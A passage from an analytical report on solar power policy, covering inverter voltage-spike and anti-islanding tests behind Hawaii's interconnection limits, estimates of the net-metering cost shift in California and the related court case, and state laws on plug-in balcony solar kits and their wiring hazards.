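The first large set of measurements supported Hawaiian Electric. Southern California Edison (SCE), a mainland utility, tested 14 household inverters and reported the results in its *Residential Solar PV Inverter Test Report* (2013). Its engineers disconnected the inverters from the grid with no appliances attached, which is the worst case, and recorded voltages of up to 300 per cent of normal. Two inverters from the same manufacturer also failed to switch off within the required two seconds of losing the grid. SCE had the same commercial interests as Hawaiian Electric, but it had measured equipment that anyone else could buy and test.

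In an earlier SCE test, engineers compared one inverter before and after a software update. They concluded that, to limit voltage spikes, inverters should react to the voltage at each instant instead of waiting to calculate an average. The size of the spike therefore depended partly on how the manufacturer had programmed the inverter.

EPRI reached a similar conclusion in 2014 with a larger inverter of the kind used on commercial buildings. When the inverter was producing 12 times as much power as the remaining load could use, the voltage peaked at 1.6 times normal. The formulas above give 3.5 to 12 times normal for that ratio, so the protection cut the spike off well below that range. The inverter shut off sooner with a large surplus because the voltage hit the limit almost at once. When output and load were equal, it kept running for several cycles of the alternating current, of about 17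 milliseconds each. EPRI tested only one model with a simple load and warned that others might behave differently.

The broadest tests took place at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory in Colorado. Hawaiian Electric worked on them with NREL and SolarCity, one of the country's largest solar leasing companies. NREL's *High Penetration PV* describes tests of five advanced inverters already on sale, with capacities from 3 to 12 kilowatts. The engineers tested 11 combinations of inverter output and load, and ran every test seven times. Repetition matters because the height of the spike depends on when the breaker opens in the alternating current's cycle.

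The voltage never exceeded 200 per cent of normal in the tests and was usually much lower. The spikes lasted from microseconds to milliseconds, which NREL considered acceptably short. NREL concluded that earlier estimates had overstated the height and duration of the spikes.

This is consistent with the 300 per cent that SCE recorded, because SCE left its inverters with no load and tested a wider range of household models, while NREL chose advanced ones. The NREL results are good evidence that a utility could safely accept more inverters like the five NREL tested, but much weaker evidence about the older equipment already on people's roofs.

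SolarCity had an obvious interest in the outcome. It split the cost of the tests equally with the US Department of Energy, and its engineers wrote the test report together with NREL's. NREL's *Mitigating Interconnection Challenges of the High Penetration Utility-Interconnected Photovoltaic (PV)* (2016) later described NREL as an "independent third party", which somewhat overstated its independence. But the test plan came from a forum of inverter manufacturers, utilities, consultants and laboratories, which limited SolarCity's ability to choose easy tests. Hawaiian Electric, which had good reason to object to poor work, also took part and cited the results when it changed its policy. Sceptics can also repeat the tests because the method is public, whereas Walker had no way to check the company's statement that his circuit was dangerous.

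### Ground faults and islands

Besides load rejection, the utility was concerned about ground faults. If a falling branch connects one of a circuit's three live wires to the ground, the breaker opens, but any generator still running can push up the voltage on the other two. With a conventional generator, that voltage can reach about 1.73 times normal (the square root of three). Special grounding transformers can prevent this, and Rosegg had named them among the upgrades that solar customers might have to buy.

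Inverters control current instead of holding a fixed voltage, so there was reason to expect a smaller voltage rise. In its simplest test arrangement, EPRI measured about 1.2 times normal voltage, lasting two cycles. The imbalance was larger with one type of transformer, but EPRI thought the transformer itself was probably the cause. Hoke, Chebahtah and colleagues then measured the effect on several commercial inverters at NREL in *Inverter Ground Fault Overvoltage Testing* (2015). A follow-up, *Ground Fault Overvoltage with Inverter-Interfaced Distributed Energy Resources* (2017), concluded that in many circumstances inverters do not need special grounding to prevent the problem. That leaves some circumstances where they do, so a utility could justify the expense on a particular circuit but not as a general rule.

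Rosegg had also warned of danger to line crews. When a section of the grid loses its connection to the rest, generators on it can keep it live, which is called islanding. A worker might then touch a wire that should be dead, or the utility might reconnect the section while its alternating current is out of step with the grid's. To prevent this, inverters have an anti-islanding function that switches them off when the grid loses power. IEEE 1547, the US standard for connecting small generators, gives them two seconds to do so.

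Voltage spikes are a danger when solar output is far above demand, but the jump in voltage also lets the inverters quickly detect that the grid connection is lost. Islands are a danger when output and demand nearly match, because the voltage can stay normal and the inverters may not detect the loss. Circuits with limits of 120 and 250 per cent both pass through that balance on many mornings and afternoons, so a cap on solar capacity does not remove the risk of islanding. The anti-islanding function has to work under either limit.

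*Inverter Anti-Islanding with Advanced Grid Support in Single- and Multi-Inverter Islands* (Hoke, 2016) reports tests deliberately designed to make it hard for inverters to detect that they had been disconnected from the grid. The engineers matched the load to the inverters' output almost exactly, so that practically no power was flowing through the breaker when they opened it. They tested three inverters from different manufacturers one at a time, then all three together, because utilities feared that several inverters might keep one another from detecting the disconnection. A computer simulated the neighbourhood's wiring and drove amplifiers connected to the real inverters, which let the engineers try many layouts without building them.

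In 244 tests of the three inverters together, the longest island lasted 632 milliseconds, less than a third of the time allowed. The longest with a single inverter lasted 711 milliseconds. No crew could reach a line that quickly, but an automatic breaker could still reclose onto a live island within that time. The inverters ran about 75 milliseconds longer on average when the settings that keep them running through brief disturbances were on. Hoke warned that other inverters, or more of them, would give different results.

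Dirksen, Bremer and Behrends report in *Experimental Validation of Islanding Detection Failure Induced by Grid-Forming Inverters* that newer inverters, designed to maintain the grid's voltage themselves, can make islanding detection fail. Hoke's tests did not cover this type, so further tests are needed before standards based on his results can be relied on for these inverters. Plug-in panels, which connect through a wall socket, pose household wiring hazards that none of these tests addressed.

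### A product standard in place of a cap

Hawaiian Electric acted on NREL's preliminary results before the final report appeared. Its January briefing for state legislators, *Fair and Sustainable Expansion of Solar Energy in Hawai`i* (2015), promised to approve the waiting customers on crowded circuits if their inverters shut off very quickly when the voltage spiked. Manufacturers could certify this themselves, using NREL's test method. The inverters would also need settings that kept them running through milder disturbances, because a grid that depends on solar power must not lose thousands of systems at once. If those settings changed later, the manufacturer or installer would pay for the update.

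The U.S. Department of Energy's *SunShot-funded Advanced Inverter Testing Enables 2,500 Solar Energy Systems to Connect* (2017) reports that more than 2,500 customers connected between October 2014 and March 2015. The company raised its limit from 120 to 250 per cent of minimum daytime load, which made room for 260 more homes on the circuit in the table. The department's *New Inverter Testing Supports Solar in Hawaii* (2016) reported that the working groups behind IEEE 1547 and UL 1741, the safety standard for inverters, were adopting NREL's test method, so the dispute in Hawaii changed the equipment that manufacturers sell nationwide.

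The condition on inverters dealt with the hazard more directly than the cap had, because it required every new system to behave safely wherever it was. Under the cap, a household with an excellent inverter had to wait if its neighbours had bought panels first, while one with a poor inverter could connect immediately on an empty circuit. The condition was also easier for entrants to meet, since a solar company can buy better inverters but cannot do anything about a full circuit. Its weak point was self-certification, which relied on the word of companies that wanted to sell inverters. SCE had found two inverters that missed the two-second rule.

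On 20 January 2015 Hawaiian Electric asked the commission to replace net metering for new customers with a programme that would credit their surplus power at a lower rate. On Oahu the credit would drop from 29.5 to about 14.7 cents a kilowatt-hour, Utility Dive reported. In its news release, reprinted as Hawai'i Free Press' *HECO Plan Rewards Solar Contractors, Cuts Payments to Solar Consumers* (2015), the company said it expected to be able to raise the limit to 250 per cent if the commission approved the new programme.

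This is the best evidence in the case that the company was using a safety limit to bargain. The height of a voltage spike does not depend on what a household earns for its surplus power, so if 250 per cent was safe with fast inverters, it was safe at either price. The company could answer that a lower credit would help the island's grid as a whole by slowing the growth of exports and encouraging people to install batteries. That is a fair argument for changing the price, but not for making a circuit's safety limit depend on it.

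Still, it is hard to argue that the limit was only about profit. SCE had measured large spikes, and Hawaiian Electric joined tests that might have shown its limit to be unnecessary. Hawaiian Electric also told legislators that it did not gain financially from changing the terms for solar, because Hawaii used decoupling, which adjusts prices so that a utility collects its approved revenue even if sales fall. Decoupling removes much of a utility's immediate loss from solar, but the utility still loses the profit it would have made on power plants it no longer needs to build.

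In February 2015 the commission's chairman and the company's president agreed in writing that the company had a duty to keep connecting customers under the existing policy, whatever the commission decided about the proposed prices.

The Hawaii PUC ruled on the prices in October 2015, in its *Distributed Energy Resources (Docket No. 2014-0192) Phase 1 Decision & Order*. It adopted technical standards for advanced inverters and closed net metering to new customers, but let existing customers keep it. New customers who used nearly all their solar power at home could install systems with no cap on their combined capacity. Those who wanted to sell their surplus would receive a lower credit, and the commission capped their combined capacity on each island.

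The second cap addressed a problem that the NREL tests had not covered. An island cannot send its midday surplus to a neighbouring state, and Hawaiian Electric could not turn household panels down, so it had to cut back output from large wind and solar farms instead. According to the 2014 presentation on Hawaii's experience, this problem would ultimately limit solar more than conditions on any single circuit. Fast inverters cannot fix a surplus that lasts all afternoon, but a cap on exports reduces it while still letting households install panels for their own use.

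## The claim that solar households shift costs onto their neighbours

Engineers settled much of Hawaii's dispute by disconnecting inverters and recording the voltage. Nobody can measure the cost shift that way, because its size depends partly on what the grid would have cost if the panels had never gone up. The arithmetic behind the claim is short:

*cost shift = what solar households save on their bills − what their panels save the utility*

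*price rise per kilowatt-hour = cost shift ÷ kilowatt-hours the utility still sells*

Solar households pay the higher price too, but they buy less power, so most of the increase falls on their neighbours.

### The formula at 0.5 and 15 per cent penetration

A hypothetical small utility serves 100,000 households that each use 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year. As in the earlier examples, it charges 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, of which 5 cents pay for fuel and 10 cents for fixed costs, and each solar household's panels generate 6,000 kilowatt-hours. If about 830 homes have panels, solar supplies 0.5 per cent of the electricity. The owners save $750,000 a year and the utility saves $250,000 on fuel, which leaves a cost shift of $500,000. The utility still sells 995 million kilowatt-hours, so it has to raise the price by 0.05 cents a kilowatt-hour to recover that amount. A household without panels pays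 $5 more a year.

At a penetration of 15 per cent, one home in four has panels. The owners save $22.5 million and the utility saves $7.5 million, so the utility has to recover the $15 million difference from the 850 million kilowatt-hours it still sells. The price rises by 1.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a household without panels pays $176 more a year. Thirty times as much solar power raises the price 35 times as much, because the utility spreads the cost over fewer kilowatt-hours.

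The table gives the change in the yearly bill of a household without panels. These figures count fuel savings as the panels' only benefit. If the panels also reduce the utility's need for power lines and plants, the cost shift shrinks or reverses.

| What each kilowatt-hour of solar power saves the utility | Change at 0.5% penetration | Change at 15% penetration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents (fuel only) | +$5 | +$176 |
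| 10 cents | +$2.50 | +$88 |
| 15 cents (the full retail price) | none | none |
| 20 cents | −$2.50 | −$88 |

The avoided cost, which is the money the panels save the utility, determines whether neighbours lose or gain. They would not notice the difference unless solar penetration was high. Utilities and solar companies have argued mostly about the avoided cost, which takes a lot of modelling to estimate, although penetration is easy to look up.

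### The size of the shift when utilities first complained

In *Putting the Potential Rate Impacts of Distributed Solar into Context*, Barbose (2017) applied a version of this formula to the whole United States to help regulators judge how much attention the problem deserved. Barbose works at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory.

At the end of 2015, net-metered solar amounted to 0.4 per cent of US electricity sales, and for most utilities the share was less than a tenth of that. Published estimates of avoided costs differ, so Barbose used a range that covers most of them, from half of a utility's average cost per kilowatt-hour to one and a half times that cost. Across that range, solar would have raised or lowered the average price by at most 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would have paid at most $3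 more.

The range was wide even for a single utility. Two 2013 studies of Arizona Public Service valued a kilowatt-hour of solar power at 3.7 cents and 24.6 cents. The utility's average price was about 12 cents, so solar households were costing their neighbours a lot of money by the first estimate and saving them even more by the second. Utilities that studied their own systems in Nebraska, Colorado and Tennessee found that solar was worth less than the average price of power, while SolarCity and an environmental group found that it was worth more in Nevada. These results fit the interests of the organisations that produced them. But Vermont's public service department, which did not sell solar panels, found one of the highest values when it counted a broad set of benefits.

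At 0.4 per cent penetration, rooftop solar could have little effect on other customers' bills, whichever side was right. By contrast, federal appliance standards and utilities' own efficiency programmes had reduced US electricity sales by an estimated 14 per cent in 2015, which also left fewer kilowatt-hours over which to spread the cost of the grid. Barbose pointed out that proposals to change net metering had spread to states with little solar power, where they took up regulators' time that might have been better spent on other influences on prices.

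Eight utilities, four of them in Hawaii, were exceptions, with solar penetration already above 5 per cent. Barbose calculated that at 10 per cent the average price could rise or fall by about 5 per cent, or half a cent, and cautioned that the avoided cost would probably decline as more people installed panels. That decline would move a utility with a lot of solar power up the table above, from the rows where neighbours gain to the rows where they lose.

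### Price changes in 48 states

Eight years later, Barbose's laboratory had enough data to look for the effect in actual prices. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) studied why prices had risen in some states and not in others. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate influence of several factors. It related the five-year change in each of the 48 contiguous states' average price, after inflation, to the growth of net-metered solar as a share of sales. The other factors included total demand, state requirements for renewable power, exposure to natural gas prices and major power cuts. They did this for five overlapping periods, the last from 2019 to 2024.

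In the two latest periods, a rise of five percentage points in solar's share was associated with a price increase of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (standard error 0.3 cents). There was no statistically reliable link in the three earlier periods, and the estimate was slightly negative in two of them. Prices fell by about 0.6 cents where total demand grew by 10 per cent, as one would expect if a largely fixed cost were spread over more sales.

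Wiser and colleagues acknowledged that higher electricity prices lead more households to buy solar panels, because the panels pay for themselves sooner. Solar and prices would therefore rise together even if solar had no effect on prices. The researchers considered the other factors in the regression plausible causes over five years, but not solar. Solar growth was also correlated with state requirements for renewable power, and their effects are difficult to separate with only 48 observations.

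As a rough check, under the formula, five percentage points of solar would raise the price by 1.1 cents only if each kilowatt-hour saved its owner about 22 cents more than it saved the utility. Even at the low end of the standard error, the gap would have to be 16 cents. Average prices in 2024 ranged from under 8 cents in North Dakota to over 27 cents in California, so a gap that large is possible only where power is expensive. The estimate therefore probably includes some reverse causation, or costs such as solar rebates, which customers pay for through their bills. Wiser and colleagues, however, thought the size reasonable and consistent with panels saving the grid less than half of what they save their owners.

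The regression included a separate term for California, where the average price rose by 6.2 cents between 2019 and 2024, more than twice as much as in any other state, mainly because of wildfires. The cost of preventing and insuring against them rose from 1.7 per cent of the three big utilities' required revenue in 2019 to 17 per cent in June 2024. The California term absorbed 5 cents of the price increase, including any unusually large solar effect there. *Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026), the laboratory's March 2026 slides on price trends, put the effect of net metering at up to about 2 cents in California and described it as highly variable between states. That upper figure is more than sixty times the largest national effect that Barbose had found for 2015, and about 7 per cent of California's average price.

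### Three estimates for California in 2024

California had credited solar households at the retail rate for nearly 30 years and had more than 2 million rooftop systems. Three groups of analysts estimated what these systems cost other customers in 2024, and they disagreed about whether the result was a net cost or a net saving.

| Source | Estimate for 2024 | Position | Counts solar power used at home? |
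|---|---|---|---|
| Public Advocates Office | $8.5 billion cost | State body that represents utility customers | Yes |
| Severin Borenstein | About $4 billion cost | Economist at the University of California, Berkeley | Yes |
| Richard McCann | $1.5 billion saving | Consultant paid by the solar trade association | No |

The Public Advocates Office is a branch of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets the prices of the state's three big private utilities. In August 2024 the office published *Rooftop solar incentive to cost customers without solar an estimated $8.5 billion*, which uses the formula above, bill savings minus avoided costs. The office estimated that the subsidy made up 21 to 27 per cent of the average bill of a household without solar panels, and that the total had risen to $8.5 billion from $3.4 billion in 2021.

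One reason for the increase was a rush of new installations before the state lowered its payments. Another was that net metering credits rise with the price of electricity. For example, if a kilowatt-hour of solar power saves the utility 8 cents (an invented figure) and the retail price is 21 cents, the shift is 13 cents. If wildfire spending then pushes the price up to 27 cents, the shift grows by almost 50%, to 19 cents, even if nobody installs another panel. The larger shift raises the price further, which raises the credit again.

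This feedback makes it hard to say what caused California's high prices. McCann, Heavner and Del Chiaro (2025), in *Rooftop Solar Reduces Costs for All Ratepayers*, blamed the utilities, whose spending on the grid had risen by 130 to 260 per cent over 8 to 12 years, almost exactly in step with prices. They argued that spending therefore explained the whole increase and that there was no cost shift. But a price is roughly total spending divided by total sales, so when sales are flat, prices rise in step with spending whether or not solar shifts costs. The comparison doesn't show what the price would have been if solar households had kept buying all their power from the utility. Utility spending can be the main reason bills rose while net metering determines who pays the increase.

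### Power that households use themselves

The gap between $8.5 billion in costs and $1.5 billion in savings is $10 billion. St. John reported in *California's rooftop solar debate is raging again* that McCann attributed nearly $4 billion of it to the treatment of solar power that households use as they generate it.

The household from the earlier example saves $450 on the half of its solar power that it uses at home and $450 on the half that it exports. Each half saves the utility $150 in fuel. The household therefore shifts $600 onto its neighbours if all its solar power counts, or $300 if only the exports count.

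McCann argues that the first half should be left out because the household owns the panels and is simply buying less from the utility, as it would if it replaced an old refrigerator. Utilities don't bill customers for the power a new refrigerator saves. Borenstein replied, in a paper that St. John quoted, that using solar power on the spot and exporting it amount to the same thing for a home connected to the grid. In his view, a household shouldn't avoid its share of grid costs just because its panels happened to match its consumption in a particular hour.

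Campbell (2024), an official at the Public Advocates Office, added that efficiency reduces a home's demand on the grid, while solar homes still rely on the grid when the sun isn't shining and so add to the peaks it must be built to meet. This difference is real, but it should be counted in the avoided cost. An efficient air conditioner saves the utility more than a solar panel does if it reduces evening demand, and the formula already allows for this.

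Borenstein and the office have the better argument about what the neighbours pay. The utility has lost $300 towards its fixed costs and has to recover that money, whether the cause was a panel or a refrigerator. McCann's comparison is more persuasive as an argument about fairness. If regulators accept that careful consumers contribute less to the grid, they need a reason to treat solar owners differently. McCann and colleagues also say that the commission treated power used at home purely as a benefit until a 2012 law, sponsored by the utility San Diego Gas & Electric, required it to count that power as a cost in a study of net metering.

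Leaving out power used at home would reduce the office's estimate to about $4.5 billion, which is still a large cost. To arrive at a saving, McCann also had to show that the grid would have been much more expensive without solar.

### What the grid would have cost without solar

In 2005 California's energy commission forecast that peak demand would grow from about 45 gigawatts to more than 60 by around 2022. Demand reached a record 52 gigawatts in September 2022, only about 2 above the 2006 record. Utilities build power plants and lines to meet the peak, which came on hot afternoons there, when panels produce a lot of power. McCann therefore credited solar with much of the gap between the forecast and the actual peak, and with avoiding the plants and lines that the higher peak would have required.

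Solar must have reduced those afternoon peaks, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between a forecast and what happened. Barbose found that electricity sales had stopped growing in almost every region of the United States by 2008 or earlier, partly because of the recession and more efficient appliances. This included regions with hardly any rooftop solar, so a forecast from 2005 would have been too high even without it.

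McCann had a stronger argument when he criticised how the Public Advocates Office had valued old panels. The office used the commission's Avoided Cost Calculator, which estimates what the next panel will save. That may be much less than a panel installed in 2010 has saved, if the older one allowed a utility to cancel a power line. Campbell defended the calculator as a public tool that the commission updates with advice from all sides, including the solar industry, but this doesn't address McCann's criticism about old panels.

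The growth of solar has made the difference larger. Panels now produce so much power at midday that the rest of the system is under most strain in the evening, when another panel without a battery does little to help. A panel could therefore have saved its owner's neighbours money in 2010 but cost them money in 2024.

McCann's report also made three smaller corrections, all reasonable to check. It said that the office had used the wrong electricity rates, overstated how much power panels produce, and ignored the money other customers save when a low-income household on a discounted rate generates its own power. The last correction credited solar households with the $80 to $160 a month that they still pay. The formula starts from the reduction in their bills, so it already accounts for those payments, and counting them again would make the shift look too small. The payments might still help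 to show whether solar households cover the cost of their service.

McCann first estimated the saving at $2.3 billion, then publicly lowered the figure after acknowledging a miscalculation. The correction counts in his favour, but his result still depends on an assumption about the last 20 years that no one can test. Borenstein's estimate and the office's differ by $4.5 billion. Both count power used at home, so the difference must come from their figures for prices, solar output or avoided costs.

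Loretta Lynch, a former president of the commission, complained that the office's figure had influenced policy without a hearing in which experts could cross-examine each other under oath. McCann's figure had not gone through one either. Berkeley Lab's estimate of up to 2 cents, or about 7 per cent of the average price, is a partial check. If the office's $8.5 billion is 21 to 27 per cent of a typical bill, Borenstein's $4 billion is 10 to 13 per cent, which is closer to Berkeley Lab's estimate. The comparison is loose because one figure covers all customers and the other only households.

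### Why a consumer advocate came to agree with the utilities

When the utilities' trade association began making this argument in 2012 and 2013, the cost shift was too small to notice nationally. A university economist and California's consumer advocate both estimated that by 2024 it was costing the state's residents billions of dollars a year. The Utility Reform Network, a separate group that campaigns for lower bills, also accepted that other customers were paying for a subsidy. Its director, Mark Toney, told St. John that he liked the idea of taxpayers covering the subsidy but thought it unrealistic.

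The Public Advocates Office does not simply repeat what the utilities say. Its *Q2 2026 Electric Rates Report* (2026) lists rooftop solar incentives third among the main causes of higher rates, after wildfire costs and spending on the grid. A body trying to help the utilities would be unlikely to rank their own spending above solar. But the office is part of the commission that cut the solar payments, and it uses the commission's methods, so it is more independent of the utilities than of the regulator.

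The utilities were therefore right that net metering could become expensive, and the delay in changing it was costly. California let customers keep their terms for 20 years, so each household that signed up added a long-term cost. Of the $8.5 billion, all but about $250 million came from customers on the two older sets of terms.

This does not show that the utilities were right to seek changes in nearly two dozen states at once. In 2017 Barbose cited a forecast that rooftop solar would still supply less than 1 per cent of electricity in more than half of the states by 2030. At that level, even panels that saved the utility nothing would raise the average price by only about a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. A rule that lowered the credit once solar passed a certain share would have reduced the cost shift in states with a lot of solar without changing the credit elsewhere.

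California had such a trigger. Its original programme limited participation to a percentage of each utility's peak demand, and new terms took effect once customers reached the limit. But the commission kept the credit close to the retail price under the new terms, which applied from 2017, and customers who joined in the next six years account for $5.7 billion of the office's estimate.

### California's new payments and the lawsuit

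In December 2022 the CPUC decided to replace net metering with net billing for new customers from April 2023. Under net billing, a household still saves the retail price of any solar power it uses immediately, but exports earn a credit based largely on avoided cost. pv magazine estimated that the change cut export payments by about 80 per cent. The credits are much higher for a few hours a year when the grid is short of power, which rewards households that add a battery.

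The table applies this to the household from the earlier example, with a credit equal to the 5 cents the utility saves on fuel. The cut is smaller than California's because the retail price in the example is lower.

| | Net metering | Net billing |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on 3,000 kWh used at home | $450 | $450 |
| Credit for 3,000 kWh exported | $450 | $150 |
| Household's total saving | $900 | $600 |
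| Utility's saving on fuel | $300 | $300 |
| Cost shift, counting all solar power | $600 | $300 |
| Cost shift, counting exports only | $300 | none |

If McCann is right that power used at home is the household's own business, net billing removes the whole cost shift, and any further charge on new solar customers would be a penalty. In Borenstein's view, half of the shift remains. Either way, net billing fits the complaint much better than Arizona Public Service's 2013 proposals did, because it ties the credit to an estimate of what the power is worth.

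St. John reported that installations dropped sharply once the new terms took effect. The news site Canary Media reported that they fell from 2023 to 2024 and remained low in 2025. Part of the fall was a return to normal after people rushed to qualify for the old terms. High interest rates also made solar loans more expensive, so the new tariff explains some of the drop but probably not all of it.

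The Public Advocates Office calculated in 2024 that a new system would pay for itself in six to seven years, compared with four to five under the previous terms. That would still be a good investment, so the collapse in sales is somewhat surprising. McCann and colleagues said the change was too abrupt for solar companies, many of which closed or laid off skilled workers. A gradual reduction would have lowered the credit to the same level with less damage.

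Three groups, the Center for Biological Diversity, the Environmental Working Group and the Protect Our Communities Foundation, challenged the new tariff in court. According to LexBlog, they argued that fewer people would install panels, that disadvantaged communities would suffer and that the commission had left out part of the value of local power. The California Court of Appeal upheld the tariff in December 2023 in *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission*. The judges relied on a 1968 precedent under which courts defer to most of the commission's interpretations of utility law.

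California's Supreme Court unanimously rejected that deferential approach in August 2025 because legislators had expanded the courts' power to review the commission's decisions since the late 1990s (Bloomberg Government, *'Deferential' Solar Case Stance Tossed by California High Court*, 2025). It sent the case back without deciding whether the tariff was lawful (Ettinger, *Wrong standard of review leads to revival of challenge to solar energy*, 2025).

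On 9 March 2026 the appeals court upheld the tariff again, this time using its own judgment about what the law meant. Bond Case Briefs' *Center for Biological Diversity, Inc. v. Public Utilities Commission* (2026) reports that the court held the commission could value imported and exported power separately and base the credit largely on avoided cost. Bloomberg Law's *California Appeals Court Upholds State’s Rooftop Solar Policy* (2026) reported that state law did not require rooftop solar to keep growing at the same pace. The second ruling is better evidence than the first that the commission followed the law, because the judges no longer had to defer to the commission. But finding the tariff lawful does not endorse any particular estimate of the cost shift.

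The groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case again in April 2026 (Center for Biological Diversity, *California’s Regressive Rooftop Solar Policy Hit With Second Appeal*, 2026). The Environmental Working Group's contact for that announcement was Bernadette Del Chiaro, who a year earlier had co-written McCann's report for the solar trade association. The connection was public, unlike Arizona Public Service's payments, and it does not weaken the legal argument. But because of it, readers should not count the trade association and the Environmental Working Group as two independent sources.

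The lawsuit concerns only new customers, while most of the estimated cost comes from existing ones. In February 2025 the CPUC suggested several ways to contain rates, including shortening the 20 years for which existing customers keep their old terms. The Public Advocates Office had already proposed moving them to net billing after ten years or when they sell their homes. McCann's argument about past savings matters more here than in the dispute over new customers, because the existing panels may have spared the state some power plants. Their owners also bought them on the understanding that the terms would last.

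## Plug-in solar panels and the safety of line workers

By the 2020s utilities and solar companies were arguing mostly about money, but a cheaper kind of solar panel revived the safety argument. A plug-in kit, also called balcony solar, has one to three panels, a small inverter and a cable that connects to a household socket. Renters can use one because it hangs from a balcony or stands in a yard. Third Act's *What is Plug-in Solar, and When Can We Use It?*, a guide by volunteer engineers and electricians who support the technology, puts the price at $1,000 to $2,000, compared with about $25,000 for a rooftop system.

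Most utilities want to require owners of plug-in kits to sign a connection agreement, as rooftop solar owners do before sending power to the grid. Brady (2026) reports in *Easy-to-use solar panels are coming, but utilities are trying to delay them* that these agreements, together with permits and other installation costs, can double the price of solar panels. Advocates have therefore asked state legislatures to exempt small kits.

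### Utah's deal and the bills that followed

Utah passed the first exemption in 2025, by a unanimous vote. Representatives of Rocky Mountain Power, the state's largest utility, had met the bill's sponsor, Representative Raymond Ward, and told him what it would have to contain for the company not to oppose it. The company kept its word, Ward said at a briefing reported by pv magazine USA (2026). The law covers kits of up to 1,200 watts that comply with the National Electrical Code, a widely used set of wiring rules, and are certified by Underwriters Laboratories (now UL Solutions) or an equivalent laboratory.

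No such certification existed at the time. Network for Public Health Law's *Plug-in Solar Panels Can Expand Access to Affordable, Renewable Energy* (2026) explains that the legislature could not order a private laboratory to write a standard, but that UL chose to do so after the law passed. UL published the standard, UL 3700, in December 2025 and launched a testing and certification programme in January 2026. Nobody could buy a kit that met the law at first, so Rocky Mountain Power initially gave up little.

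By March 2026 legislators around the country had introduced some 30 similar bills, and utilities had persuaded lawmakers in Georgia, Arizona, New Mexico, Washington and Wyoming to delay theirs. Emily Pateuk, a lobbyist for Georgia's cooperative utilities, told a hearing that the cooperatives opposed the bill partly to protect line workers, and the committee's chairman then declined to hold a vote. In Wyoming, Rocky Mountain Power's attorney, Nathan Nicholas, objected that without connection agreements the company would not know where the kits were or whether they were certified, and lawmakers let the bill die.

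None of those five states has passed a law since, but nine others have. DSIRE Insight's *Plug-In Solar Legislation Update* (2026) sets out the terms of the seven laws that governors signed between April and July. New Jersey followed (Lewis, *New Jersey just made plug-in solar panels legal*, 2026), and then California (Climate Solutions News, *California Legalises Plug-In Solar for Renters and Homeowners*, 2026).

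| State | Signed | Limit (watts) | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2025 | 1,200 | Certification and compliance with the electrical code |
| Maine | 6 April 2026 | 1,200 | Above 420 watts: licensed electrician, separate circuit, notice to utility |
| Virginia | 22 April 2026 | 1,200 | Landlords cannot forbid kits; no net metering |
| Colorado | 7 May 2026 | 1,920 | One kit per customer |
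| Maryland | 12 May 2026 | 1,200 | Up to 391 watts: no certification rules that would require rewiring |
| Connecticut | 4 June 2026 | 1,200 | Must not power the building's wiring in an outage |
| Vermont | 16 June 2026 | 1,200 | Same outage rule; no net metering |
| New Hampshire | 2 July 2026 | 1,200 | Utility may set up a way for customers to report kits |
| New Jersey | By 1 September 2026 | 1,200 as introduced | No permit or utility approval |
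| California | 30 September 2026 | 1,200 | No utility permission; in force from 1 January 2027 |

New York's legislature has also passed a bill. As of 19 November, 16 mayors were still urging the governor to sign it, according to a campaign release, readMedia's *16 Mayors Including Syracuse & Rochester Urge Governor Hochul to Sign SUNNY Act* (2026). In October a member of Congress introduced the first federal bill, which would require state regulators to consider removing obstacles to the kits.

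### Power on a line that should be dead

Utilities have mostly warned lawmakers about the danger during outages. If a panel kept working when the grid failed, its power could flow through the house's wiring to the street. The transformer that normally lowers the grid's voltage for the house would raise the voltage of the panel's power, so a line worker might touch a wire that should be dead but carries thousands of volts.

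Anti-islanding, the automatic shut-off that worked within a second in Hoke's tests, addresses this danger. Third Act says that kits meeting UL 3700 will use inverters that also meet UL 1741, which requires this shut-off.

The small size of a kit also reduces the risk. As in Hawaii, an island is dangerous only when output and demand nearly match. A group of houses usually draws much more than 1,200 watts, so the voltage collapses and the inverter switches off. Output and demand could nearly match if a fallen branch cut off one or two houses using little power, so the shut-off still has to work.

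Portable petrol generators, which households already own, pose the same hazard and are more dangerous because they have no such shut-off. If someone connects one to the house's wiring during an outage, it will keep feeding the street. Smith and Arthur (2026) compared the two for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy in *Disproportionate Regulation of Residential Plug-In Solar* and found plug-in solar safer, according to Hytrek (2026) in *What happened to Illinois' plug-in solar bill*. The alliance promotes solar power, but this conclusion follows from how the machines work.

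Ken Boyce, a vice president of UL Solutions, told Brady that technology could reduce the danger to utility workers. UL's white paper on plug-in solar, as summarised in pv magazine's *Ensuring safety of plug-in solar* (2026), names three main hazards: overloaded wiring, live plug pins and ground-fault devices that stop protecting people. The danger to line workers, which utilities put first, is not among them. Utilities may emphasise it partly because they are responsible for their own lines but not for the wiring behind a customer's meter.

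### Hazards inside the house

Each household circuit has a breaker in the main electrical panel that cuts the power when too much current passes through it. A plug-in solar kit adds current to the circuit past the breaker, which cannot detect that current. For example, if a kit producing 10 amps is plugged into a 15-amp circuit, and an air conditioner and a hair dryer further along the same wire draw 12 amps each, only 14 of the 24 amps come through the breaker, so it does not trip. The wire between the kit and the appliances carries all 24 amps and may overheat.

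The worst case, treating the breaker as if it tripped exactly at its rating, is

*undetected current = breaker rating + (kit's watts ÷ voltage)*

The table applies this to several limits. The first row is Germany's 800-watt limit, on a typical German circuit of 230 volts and 16 amps. The other rows are for a 120-volt, 15-amp American circuit.

| Kit | Current it adds | Most the wire could carry undetected | Excess over breaker rating |
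|---|---|---|---|
| 800 W, Germany | 3.5 A | 19.5 A | 22% |
| 391 W, United States | 3.3 A | 18.3 A | 22% |
| 420 W, United States | 3.5 A | 18.5 A | 23% |
| 1,200 W, United States | 10 A | 25 A | 67% |

The 391-watt figure in several American bills is therefore the German limit adjusted for American wiring. A 1,200-watt kit can overload a shared circuit three times as much as a 391-watt kit. Putting the kit on its own circuit removes the problem, because no appliances on that wire can draw the extra current. Maine requires a separate circuit for kits above 420 watts.

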